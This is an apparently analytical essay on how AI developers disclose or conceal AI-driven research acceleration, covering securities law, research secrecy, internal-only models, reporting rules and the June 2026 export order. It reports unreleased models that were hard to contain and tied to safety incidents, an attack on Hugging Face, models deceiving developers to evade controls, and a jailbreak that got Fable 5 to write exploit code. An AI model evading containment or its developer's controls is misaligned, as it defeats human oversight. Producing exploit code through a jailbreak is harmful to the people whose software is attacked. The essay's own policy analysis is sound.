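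Under the reasoning in the Alphabet case, the accuracy of "may imminently meet" depends on whether Anthropic had already concluded by November 2 that it expected a doubling. If so, it had met its own threshold, and "may" presented as a possibility something that had already happened. If its staff were still undecided, the sentence was accurate. The public record does not show which day they decided. This may also matter little legally, because section 11 applies to the registration statement as it stood when it took effect on November 18, and Anthropic had replaced the sentence on November 10.

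### Penalties for false claims about AI

The SEC has punished several smaller companies for claiming AI capabilities they did not have. In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had claimed that it fed clients' personal data, such as spending and social media activity, into an AI that picked investments. It had never built the system, and it kept making the claim after admitting this to SEC examiners in 2021. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" but could not support the description. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

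In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for people to take orders, but people had to help with the vast majority of orders. The SEC ordered Presto not to break the law again and imposed no fine, partly because Presto's finances were poor.

The most serious of these cases involves Nate, a shopping app company. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million by telling investors that the app's AI could complete online purchases without human help. In April 2025, federal prosecutors and the SEC charged him with fraud. Prosecutors alleged that the true automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere entered the orders by hand. Each of the two criminal charges carries a maximum of 20 years in prison.

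### What the law reaches

All these cases involved facts that an investigator could check, such as whether a system existed or whether software or a person placed the order. Some claims about research acceleration can also be checked, including Anthropic's figure for code written by Claude and OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays. A company that invented such a figure would be taking a serious risk. But no investigator can look up whether research is going twice as fast, and a company can defend almost any reasonable estimate as a sincere opinion. The law thus gives companies a reason to publish exact counts of activity and let readers infer the acceleration.

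Vague optimistic statements carry even less legal risk. Courts call them puffery and usually hold that no reasonable investor would rely on them. OpenAI's phrase "meaningfully accelerating research progress" might well count as puffery, because nobody can say what measurement would prove it false.

Securities law is also much better at deterring overstatement than concealment. Section 11 compensates buyers who paid more than their shares were worth, so buyers who paid too little because a company hid good news have no loss to recover. Buyers could lose money if hidden acceleration later led to costly regulation, but members of the public who needed an earlier warning cannot sue as investors. Silence is also often legal. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company's silence violates Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements only if it makes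 something else the company said misleading. Companies have less room to stay silent in a prospectus, because SEC rules require them to describe their material risks there.

The case against Nate's founder shows that the fraud rules cover unlisted companies. But unlisted companies do not normally have to publish regular reports, so outsiders have fewer statements to check. Investors in these companies may also prefer a quiet settlement to a lawsuit that could destroy their investment.

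OpenAI has also submitted a confidential draft S-1 (PitchBook, 2026), but there was no sign of a public version by early December 2026. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* named Cooley and Wachtell in September as the law firms working on the offering. Under the SEC staff's procedure, a company must publish its registration statement and the earlier confidential drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. It can also withdraw at any time, sometimes without the public ever hearing about it (Garfinkle, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*). If OpenAI goes ahead, readers will be able to compare its description of the automated research intern in September with what it is willing to tell investors under section 11.

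## Secrecy about methods and the unexplained Mythos gains

Securities law requires companies to tell investors about their risks but generally lets them keep their technical methods secret. AI companies have strong commercial reasons for this secrecy, which also hides much of the evidence about why their models improve. In April 2026, it prevented outsiders from checking Anthropic's explanation for an unusually large jump in the ability of its best model.

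### Why a research method is worth hiding

A better method for training AI models is easier to copy than a jet engine, which requires a firm to build factories and learn to make the parts. A rival AI firm that hears of the method already has the chips and the engineers, and may need only a few hundred lines of code. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, without publishing how it had trained it. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a comparable model and published its method. Within days, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model with about $30 of computing.

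Patents give AI methods little protection. American courts often reject patents on mathematical methods as abstract ideas. An applicant also has to describe the invention, and the patent office normally publishes the description after 18 months. A rival could then use the method on its own servers, where the inventor would struggle to detect it. Google obtained a patent covering the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and its competitors built their businesses on transformers anyway.

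A method that speeds up research also gives a lead that grows. Suppose efficiency normally triples each year. A company with a one-off trick that triples efficiency stays three times ahead until a rival copies the trick, which erases the lead. A company that doubles the pace of its research improves ninefold in the first year, while its rival improves threefold. If the rival then copies the method, both move at the new pace, but the first company is still three times ahead because it has made discoveries that the rival lacks. A second year of secrecy would make the lead ninefold.

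Real leads are smaller because discoveries also leak. California, where most leading American developers are based, does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Secrecy also makes recruiting harder, since many researchers want public credit for their work.

### How the companies stopped publishing

In January 2016, weeks after OpenAI launched, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever emailed Elon Musk and other colleagues that the organisation should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He thought "it's totally OK to not share the science", although sharing was useful for recruitment in the meantime. OpenAI published the email in 2024 during a dispute with Musk.

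By March 2023, OpenAI was following this plan. Its GPT-4 report left out the model's size, training data, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. Google DeepMind kept publishing longer. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and had made approval harder to get. A researcher there told the newspaper that he could not imagine the company releasing Google's 2017 transformer paper under the new rules.

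In 2026 these companies publish a lot about their models' capabilities and dangers, but much less about how they make them. Anthropic's August risk report ran to 186 pages, by Mowshowitz's count. In its April document on Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a session in which the model wrote a faulty tutorial on chip optimisation, but blacked out which technique its production models use.

Anthropic also withholds most of its measurements of research acceleration. In June, it relied partly on unpublished internal measures to conclude that Mythos 5 had not crossed its acceleration threshold. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be fully transparent about these measures "for competitive reasons" and pointed readers to the figures in its essay on recursive self-improvement.

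### The jump in April 2026

Anthropic introduced its capability index, AECI, in the document on Mythos Preview. On this index, the company's recent progress was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as its earlier progress, depending on where Anthropic placed the break between the two periods.

The top of that range is unreliable because it depends on a single new model. It puts the break at Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only two months before Mythos Preview. An error of three points in Mythos Preview's score would change the apparent later rate by 18 points a year, more than the entire old rate of about 15. The margin of error was at least three points, because few of Anthropic's benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

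Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend line for Anthropic's earlier models. That trend had risen by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of it.

Outside measurements gave mixed results. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reported that outsiders who converted the score to Epoch AI's public index found Mythos Preview roughly on trend. A reader replied that this was not an independent test because the conversion used Anthropic's own scores. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen benchmarks and put the model's hacking ability about seven months ahead of trend. *How good is Mythos?* found that some hacking results were consistent with anything from exactly on trend to several months ahead.

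### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the weaker models available at the time. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive. It said outside reviewers had received more detail and referred readers to its section on external testing. That section describes how well Mythos Preview did on research tasks but doesn't give the reviewers' opinion on what caused the gains.

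Anthropic's other arguments are about different questions. It pointed out that a model's score reflects the work that went into building it, so the jump could at most be due to the model's predecessors. That is a good reason not to attribute the jump to Mythos Preview, but if those predecessors had doubled the pace of research, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold even earlier. It also argued that the productivity gain its staff reported was too small to double overall progress.

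Anthropic investigated early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions, and each contribution turned out to be smaller than reported or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. These findings are useful evidence about what Mythos Preview could do once built, but not about how Anthropic built it. Anthropic also acknowledged some selection bias, because it had focused on claims in the model's favour. It could have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

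Anthropic credited the gains it identified to human research, but did not say how much of the jump they accounted for. Its claim also concerns who made the advances, while its threshold concerns how fast they are made. Suppose a researcher has an idea that takes 20 experiments to develop. If coding each one takes her two days by hand and half a day with AI, then AI cuts the coding from 40 days to 10, and the advance comes a month sooner even though the idea was entirely hers.

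Interviews are also an uncertain way to measure how much AI helped. In METR's first trial, programmers thought AI had helped them when it had slowed them down. If Anthropic's researchers made the same mistake, AI helped even less than they said. But researchers who have just made an important advance may understate AI's help because they have a reason to claim the credit.

### What outsiders could work out

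Todd considered four explanations for the jump: luck or catching up, an unusually large training run, a model that had learned general skills for long tasks, and AI speeding up research. He found the first two most plausible. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous best model, and Todd took this as a sign that it was about five times as large.

Todd argued against AI as the cause by estimating how much it had sped up progress. By his reading of Anthropic's index, the company had made six months of progress in two, three times the usual pace. In February, the median estimate among its researchers was that Opus 4.6 made them about twice as productive. Even if that was right, Cotra's square-root rule and Redwood's estimate that two-thirds of progress comes from algorithms imply that AI made overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Todd thought such staff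 estimates were too high, which would make AI's effect even smaller.

The arithmetic makes it likely that Anthropic was right to say AI had not caused most of the jump. It gives much less support to the claim that human research did, because a bigger training run would explain the jump equally well. However, there is a precedent for a human cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an earlier acceleration on several measures, which seemed to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. People had developed the methods behind those models when AI contributed much less to research.

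The cause of the gains affects whether they are likely to continue. A company can't keep making its training runs five times larger every few months, but it can reuse a better research method, and AI that speeds up research could help build AI that speeds it up more. At first the evidence suggested a single jump. Mythos 5, released two months after Mythos Preview, scored 161.3, up from its predecessor's 158.9. That is about 14 points a year, almost exactly the old rate, and Anthropic concluded that the old trend had continued from a higher starting point. But each score had a margin of error of roughly three or four points, so the results could easily fit a pace twice as fast.

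According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic still believed in August that AI had not caused the jump to Mythos. In the autumn METR found evidence of a lasting change in pace, which it attributed mostly to AI. This is compatible with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, because human research or a larger training run could have produced the first jump and AI could have become the main cause afterwards.

### A secret that fits either explanation

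If Anthropic's researchers did invent a powerful new method, the company would want to hide it from OpenAI and Google. If Claude had contributed much of that method, the company would still want to hide it, and would also have a motive to play down Claude's part, because AI-driven acceleration could trigger its safety policy. Anthropic would make the same public statement in both cases. Because it has a good commercial reason for secrecy either way, its refusal to give details does not make its explanation more or less likely to be true.

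Outside reviewers can help only if they see enough evidence and can say what they think. When METR tested Mythos 5 in June, it found the model roughly on trend and wrote that "a small amount of additional evidence" from Anthropic suggested this finding was correct. No outside reviewer published even a cautious opinion like this on what caused the April jump.

Anthropic could have said more without teaching its rivals much. It could have estimated how many of the 5.8 points came from the human advances. It could have said when its researchers first proposed the main ideas and how heavily they used Claude to test them. It could also have let a reviewer who knew the details say whether they agreed.

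### When it pays to reveal a lead

A company in a research race might also gain by showing its rivals how far ahead it is. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) models two firms developing competing products in two stages. The leader has finished the first stage and can reveal its result before either firm pays for the second. Revealing the result signals that the leader intends to continue, since a firm about to quit would not bother, and may persuade the rival to give up. But the rival can also use the result to improve its own work.

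For example, first-stage results might be scored from 0 to 100, with the leader at 80 and the rival equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. If the rival knows that the leader is continuing, it needs a score of at least 50 for the second stage to be worth paying for. If the leader stays silent, the rival thinks the leader may have quit, and continues with a score of 30 or more. The leader expects a profit of 30 if the rival gives up and 12 if both finish.

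When the leader reveals its result of 80, a rival with a result of x closes a fraction s of the gap, moving up to x + s(80 − x).

| Leader's choice | Chance that the rival gives up | Leader's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 30% | 17.4 |
| Reveal, and the rival closes 20% of the gap | 42.5% | 19.65 |
| Reveal, and the rival closes 40% of the gap | 30% | 17.4 |
| Reveal, and the rival closes 60% of the gap | 5% | 12.9 |

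When copying is hard, the leader does better to reveal its result, because doing so deters some rivals and helps the others only slightly. At 40% the two effects cancel out. Above that, the leader does better to stay silent, because even a rival with a poor result can reach 50 by copying. In this example, the rival's response to silence is fixed. In Gill's full model, the rival also considers why the leader is silent, but Gill still finds that, where competition is weak, leaders become more secretive as copying gets easier.

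Gill also found that a leader may reveal fairly good results and hide very good ones, because a rival learns most from the best results. In the example, if the rival can close half the gap, the leader should reveal a result of 60 but hide one of 80. Outsiders who judged the leader by its revealed results would then underestimate it most when it was furthest ahead.

AI companies have even less reason to reveal their methods than this leader does. None of the large developers seems likely to quit the race because a competitor is ahead. In Gill's model, when both firms would continue regardless, revealing a result can only help the rival, so the leader keeps it secret.

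But companies can show evidence of a lead without revealing the method behind it. Rivals learn little from a benchmark score, but it can still impress customers and investors. Gill cites earlier work by Bhattacharya and Ritter in which a firm reveals research results to show financial markets that its prospects are good. Together, these incentives explain fairly well the 2026 pattern of companies announcing results loudly while hiding how they got them.

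*Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* analyses a race that is closer to AI research. Two firms compete to develop a product, and each can use a slow existing technology or first look for a faster one. If the prize is large enough, a firm that finds the faster technology hides it, even when it could license it to its rival, and innovation slows down overall. This slowdown counts as a loss in the model, though people who think AI is advancing too quickly might welcome it.

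### Flerov's letter to Stalin

When scientists stop publishing, outsiders can sometimes infer that they are working in secret. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, and were surprised by how little response they got from abroad. Early in 1942 Flerov, then an air force lieutenant, looked through foreign physics journals in a university library in Voronezh. American papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing, and the names of the leading physicists who used to write them were missing too. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

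He was right. American physicists had voluntarily agreed to withhold such papers and began doing so in 1940. Historians disagree about how much the letter mattered, because Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research. But his inference was sound, since fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics and it was hard to explain otherwise why so many prominent people would drop it at once.

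Silence is strong evidence for an explanation only if it would be much less likely otherwise, as two examples with invented probabilities show. Suppose Flerov had at first thought a secret project 20% likely. If such a silence had a 90% chance of occurring with a project and a 5% chance without one, he should have raised his estimate to about 82%. Now suppose an outsider thinks AI and people are equally likely to have caused a jump in capability at an AI company. If the company would hide its methods 95% of the time when AI was the cause and 90% of the time when people were, its silence should raise the outsider's estimate that AI was the cause only from 50% to about 51%.

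The history of publication supports the second calculation. OpenAI had stopped describing its training methods by 2023, when AI did far less of the company's research than it does now, so the silence began before any acceleration it might now conceal. Flerov also had to work out only whether a project existed. AI companies are already known to be trying to automate research, and their silence is very weak evidence of how far they have got.

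A change in what a company reports would be more informative, although it can have an innocent cause. In April, Anthropic published the ratio between its recent and earlier rates of progress. In June, it instead reported how far Mythos 5 stood above the old trend. An outsider could suspect that the ratio had become embarrassing, but it was also a poor measure, since it ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on the choice of breakpoint.

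## Models used only inside the company

When a company hides its methods, outsiders can usually still see the results by testing its models once they are on sale. They lose that evidence if the company keeps a model for its own staff. Anthropic had at least one such model by July 2026, called "Model 2" in its August risk report.

### Reasons to keep the best model private

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. They asked the researchers whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research.

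The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a release would help rivals. Competitors can use a released model for their own research or train a cheaper model on its answers, which is called distillation. One PhD student expected companies to keep their largest models and distil them into cheaper ones for sale. Outsiders would then be testing a model that was, by design, weaker than the company's best.

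Ten interviewees mentioned computing power, since chips that are serving customers cannot also run experiments. One former employee of a leading company guessed that $100,000 of computing might do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries. If so, the company would have to charge customers ten times its computing costs to gain as much from selling access. Six raised security, including the risk of other people misusing the model.

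Keeping a model internal also lets a company avoid outside testing. Anyone with an account can look for faults in a released model, but only people the company invites can examine an internal one. An interviewee at a nonprofit called internal-only use "a big risk factor, because there's just less information".

The main pressure against keeping models internal is the need for money. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year", which requires growing revenue. Other interviewees thought that staff would leak the models' existence, or that companies like boasting about their models too much to hide them.

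According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to reserve such models increasingly for internal or government use. But in the detailed results, only 10 of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected internal use, while 4 expected public release and 6 thought it would depend on the company or fall somewhere in between. The sample is also far from random, because the researchers invited 182 people and only seven participants worked at a leading AI company at the time. The interviews are therefore more useful for understanding people's reasons than for forecasting what companies will do.

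### Axios's report of November 24

Anthropic and OpenAI sell powerful models while holding stronger ones back, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Axios that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models internal, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

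An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Anthropic also said it had delayed the first phase of training for a recent model to allow more security work. Neither company disputed in its reply that the stronger models exist.

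The sources were anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. Employees who want a slowdown have a reason to stress the danger, and a story about a model too powerful to sell can also impress investors. Anthropic had completed its share offering four days earlier, so the story came too late to help it sell those shares, but OpenAI's offering was still to come.

METR saw scores for Anthropic's unreleased models, but outsiders tend to learn what an internal model can do when the company announces a success or when something goes wrong. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. She also reports that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

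### How a longer delay can hide faster progress

Outsiders usually track a company's progress by its release dates. If the company always releases its models two months after its staff get them, outsiders see the full extent of any acceleration, but two months late. If the delay grows, progress looks slower to outsiders than it is.

Suppose a company's models used to improve by 10 points a year on some scale and now improve by 20. At the start of a year, its newest public model is two months behind its best internal one. By the end of the year, the gap is eight months. The public models have advanced by only six months' worth of internal progress that year, which is 10 points, so people who see only the releases would observe no acceleration.

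In general, the public pace equals the internal pace multiplied by 1 − g, where g is how many months the delay grows each month. In the example g is one half, which cancels the doubling. The company has made no false statement, and it may have held its models back only to test them for longer. But it can't hide a steady acceleration this way forever, because once the delay stops growing, the public models also improve by 20 points a year.

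Private models also matter for distinguishing a lasting acceleration from a single jump. Anthropic's capability index, AECI, used to rise by about 15 points a year. If that pace doubled permanently after Mythos Preview, a model finished two months later should score only 2.5 points higher than it would after a single jump, and one finished six months later should score 7.5 points higher. The scores have a margin of error of three or four points, so the later model is much more informative. Anthropic's latest models were internal, so METR's evidence for a lasting acceleration depended on them.

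A release also doesn't reveal everything a company can do with a model. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who guesses that AI companies use roughly 10,000 times more computing power on their models than ordinary users do.

### METR's tests of public models

On November 20, 2026, two weeks after its report on Anthropic, METR published an evaluation of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The study shows what outsiders can measure without a company's private records. METR had people and models attempt the same tasks, and rated each task's difficulty by how long people took. It also added open-ended tasks and some that it estimated would take people far longer than any in its earlier set.

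According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

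The tests METR ran cover open-ended work, which Anthropic's index largely misses. METR could run them because it had access to the models, but it did not have access to Anthropic's unreleased models. Outsiders therefore have results from a broad set of tests for older models, but only a narrow set of second-hand scores for newer ones. If an internal model had learned to design useful tests by October, METR's November results would not have shown it.

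### What developers must report

A few laws and codes now cover internal use. Most of the duties in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) apply to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows SB 53. In the European Union, companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

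| Rules | In force | Duties that bear on internal use | Who receives the reports | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | Summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months; critical safety incidents within 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The developer's general safety framework and, from 2027, a yearly anonymized summary of incidents |
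| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Similar summaries; safety incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The developer's framework and a yearly report by the office |
| EU code of practice | Since August 2025; the European Commission gained the power to fine companies under the AI Act in August 2026 | Risk assessment throughout a model's development; a full safety report before the model goes on the EU market; serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Summaries at most |

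None of these rules requires developers to publish how much AI speeds up their research. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through a single incident of certain kinds. A doubling in the pace of research is not such an incident, although it could make one happen sooner. A developer could therefore file every summary on time without mentioning acceleration.

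SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model they make available to others, but not on models they use only internally. The EU code addresses AI research acceleration more directly, listing the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that companies should consider. But the AI Act mainly regulates models on the European market. Its preamble exempts models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could argue about whether building the next commercial model is "essential".

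The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and Anthropic made that much in sales about every 11 minutes in the spring of 2026. SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but not employees who tell a journalist that progress is faster than the public thinks.

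### The incident OpenAI did not disclose

OpenAI disclosed one security incident in its September post, but evidence had emerged days earlier of another that it had not disclosed. This weakens the argument that the September disclosure shows a general habit of openness at OpenAI.

It doesn't establish that OpenAI broke a reporting law. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened, so many serious security failures would not qualify. The main exception is a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. California also keeps individual incident reports confidential, so the public could not tell whether a company had reported an incident.

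### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

Federal investigators can ask for more information than the reporting laws require. On October 14, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI said it would "engage constructively". The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs a federal task force on superintelligence that has told AI companies to immediately report rogue behaviour by their models.

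The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, the day the company publicly filed its prospectus. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that individuals at other AI companies received similar demands, but the agency did not name them. Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change its models.

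The subpoenas cover both marketing and incidents, so the FTC could compare what a company advertised with what its staff knew. A charge of overstatement or concealment requires that comparison. But the FTC is investigating harm to consumers, and an internal-only model has no customers. The agency would need to link the model to something people bought, for example through a safety claim that an internal incident had shown to be false. Companies' responses to these subpoenas are also exempt from public records requests, so outsiders may learn little unless the FTC sues.

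### Whether reporting rewards ignorance

Reporting duties can discourage concealment even when the reports are confidential, because a company takes a risk if it tells the public something different from what it told the regulator. METR noticed the difference between the two versions of Anthropic's August estimate only because Anthropic had written both down.

The same case shows the danger of asking companies only for what they already know. METR could derive its figure of 1.97 because Anthropic tracks leading indicators of acceleration. A company that kept no such records could truthfully say it had no estimate, and would avoid headlines and awkward amendments to its prospectus. SB 53 has some of this weakness because it calls for a summary of "any assessment". A developer can't skip assessment entirely, since its published framework must explain how it handles the risks of internal use.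 But it can largely choose how closely to look, and proposals to ban self-improving AI give it another reason not to.

Companies can't do without some measurements. They need benchmark scores to decide which changes to keep, and they track pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first phase of training. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss can forecast how strong a model will be after that phase. A company that stopped recording these measurements would damage its own research. It could much more easily stop polling its staff or trying to estimate how much of its progress comes from AI.

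A reporting rule would therefore be hardest to evade if it covered records that companies keep anyway, such as the date each model reached most employees and its scores on a fixed set of tests. In the example of the growing delay, a regulator with those dates would see progress of 20 points a year instead of 10. Dates and scores also reveal little about a company's methods. But they would not show that AI caused the acceleration, and fixed tests become less useful as models master them or companies train for them. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed saw a similar problem with safety thresholds. He thought that the more concretely people define them, the less closely they match the real danger.

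Some companies have begun to publish such records voluntarily. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's pretraining loss trend since GPT-3.5. He proposed that each developer commit not to pass certain limits until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's curve on December 4 and noted that developers rarely share such data. Pretraining loss does not measure gains from reinforcement learning, the later phase in which models learn to write code and solve problems, so a company could greatly speed up progress in that phase without changing the curve.

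Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff, so that they can monitor these figures and report incidents. The evaluators could notice if Anthropic stopped measuring something inconvenient. But Anthropic could withdraw their access, just as it dropped METR's check on its use of computing power.

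## The June 2026 export order, fear of a race and fear of government takeover

A company deciding whether to disclose that AI is speeding up its research has to consider how the government might respond. In March 2026 the US government excluded Anthropic's Claude from military systems after a dispute over military use, and in June it forced the company to withdraw its two newest models after a report about hacking. Neither action was about research acceleration, but other developers could see that officials act quickly and with little warning when a model alarms them.

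### The export order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend software. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. InfoQ (2026) cites reports that Amazon's security team took the findings to the White House.

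On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to all developers "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

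The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that either was enough. The rule concerns certain countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country. A person who prompts Fable 5 also receives only an answer, not the model, and the department had long treated cloud computing as a service rather than an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. A customer with employees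 in Canada sued on June 23. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July a senior Commerce official told a House committee that the order had gone through no interagency review and had not needed one.

The department relented without the courts having to settle the matter. On June 26 it let selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside its testers and a significant amount of computing power. It was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

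### The supply-chain designation

Anthropic's quarrel with the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) began earlier. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from the court's opinion. On February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth determined that Claude presented a significant supply-chain risk, and on March 6 the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

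Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different statutes, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation in March and struck it down on August 27. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic, and observed that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a danger, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which in April refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. On September 25, the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's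 Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case.

The majority relied partly on Anthropic's own statements about Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that it builds restrictions into the model, and its executives had described training it to follow a set of principles. The judges reasoned that Claude might therefore refuse a task in the middle of a military operation. They held that the department had excluded Claude because the company refused a contract term, not because of its views on regulation. Even so, a developer's lawyers could conclude from the case that candid public statements about how a model works may later be used as evidence against the developer.

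### What other developers could conclude

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. But when Anthropic tested the technique from the Amazon report, every model it tried could produce the same exploit, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5. If that result is right, the government reacted more to the reputation of Anthropic's new models than to what the researchers had demonstrated. Impressive claims about research acceleration might draw a similar response.

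The feud over military use may also explain the export order, and Judge Lin's finding of retaliation makes this more plausible. But concern about capability probably played a real part too, since OpenAI had no such feud and still limited its GPT-5.6 models at first to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration and said that this should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

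Developers also can't tell which claims would bring trouble, which gives them a reason to say less about anything that might. An executive order of June 2 called for a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. Just Security pointed out that the order created no mandatory licence, and that the president could not have created one without a statute. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "'voluntary' in name only". In October it was still unclear which models it covered (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

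Keeping a model internal would offer only partial protection. The June order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, so it could have taken the best research tools away from part of the research staff for two weeks. Keeping the model internal would still help, because people outside the company can't send the White House a report about a model they have never used. Amazon found the jailbreak because Anthropic had released the model.

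Anthropic responded by sharing more with the government, offering officials early access and advance copies of its reports on misuse. It also repeated that the law should let the government block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process. Other developers might decide that it is safest to inform officials early and in private, which would reduce concealment from the government but not from the public.

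### Compulsory direction and nationalization

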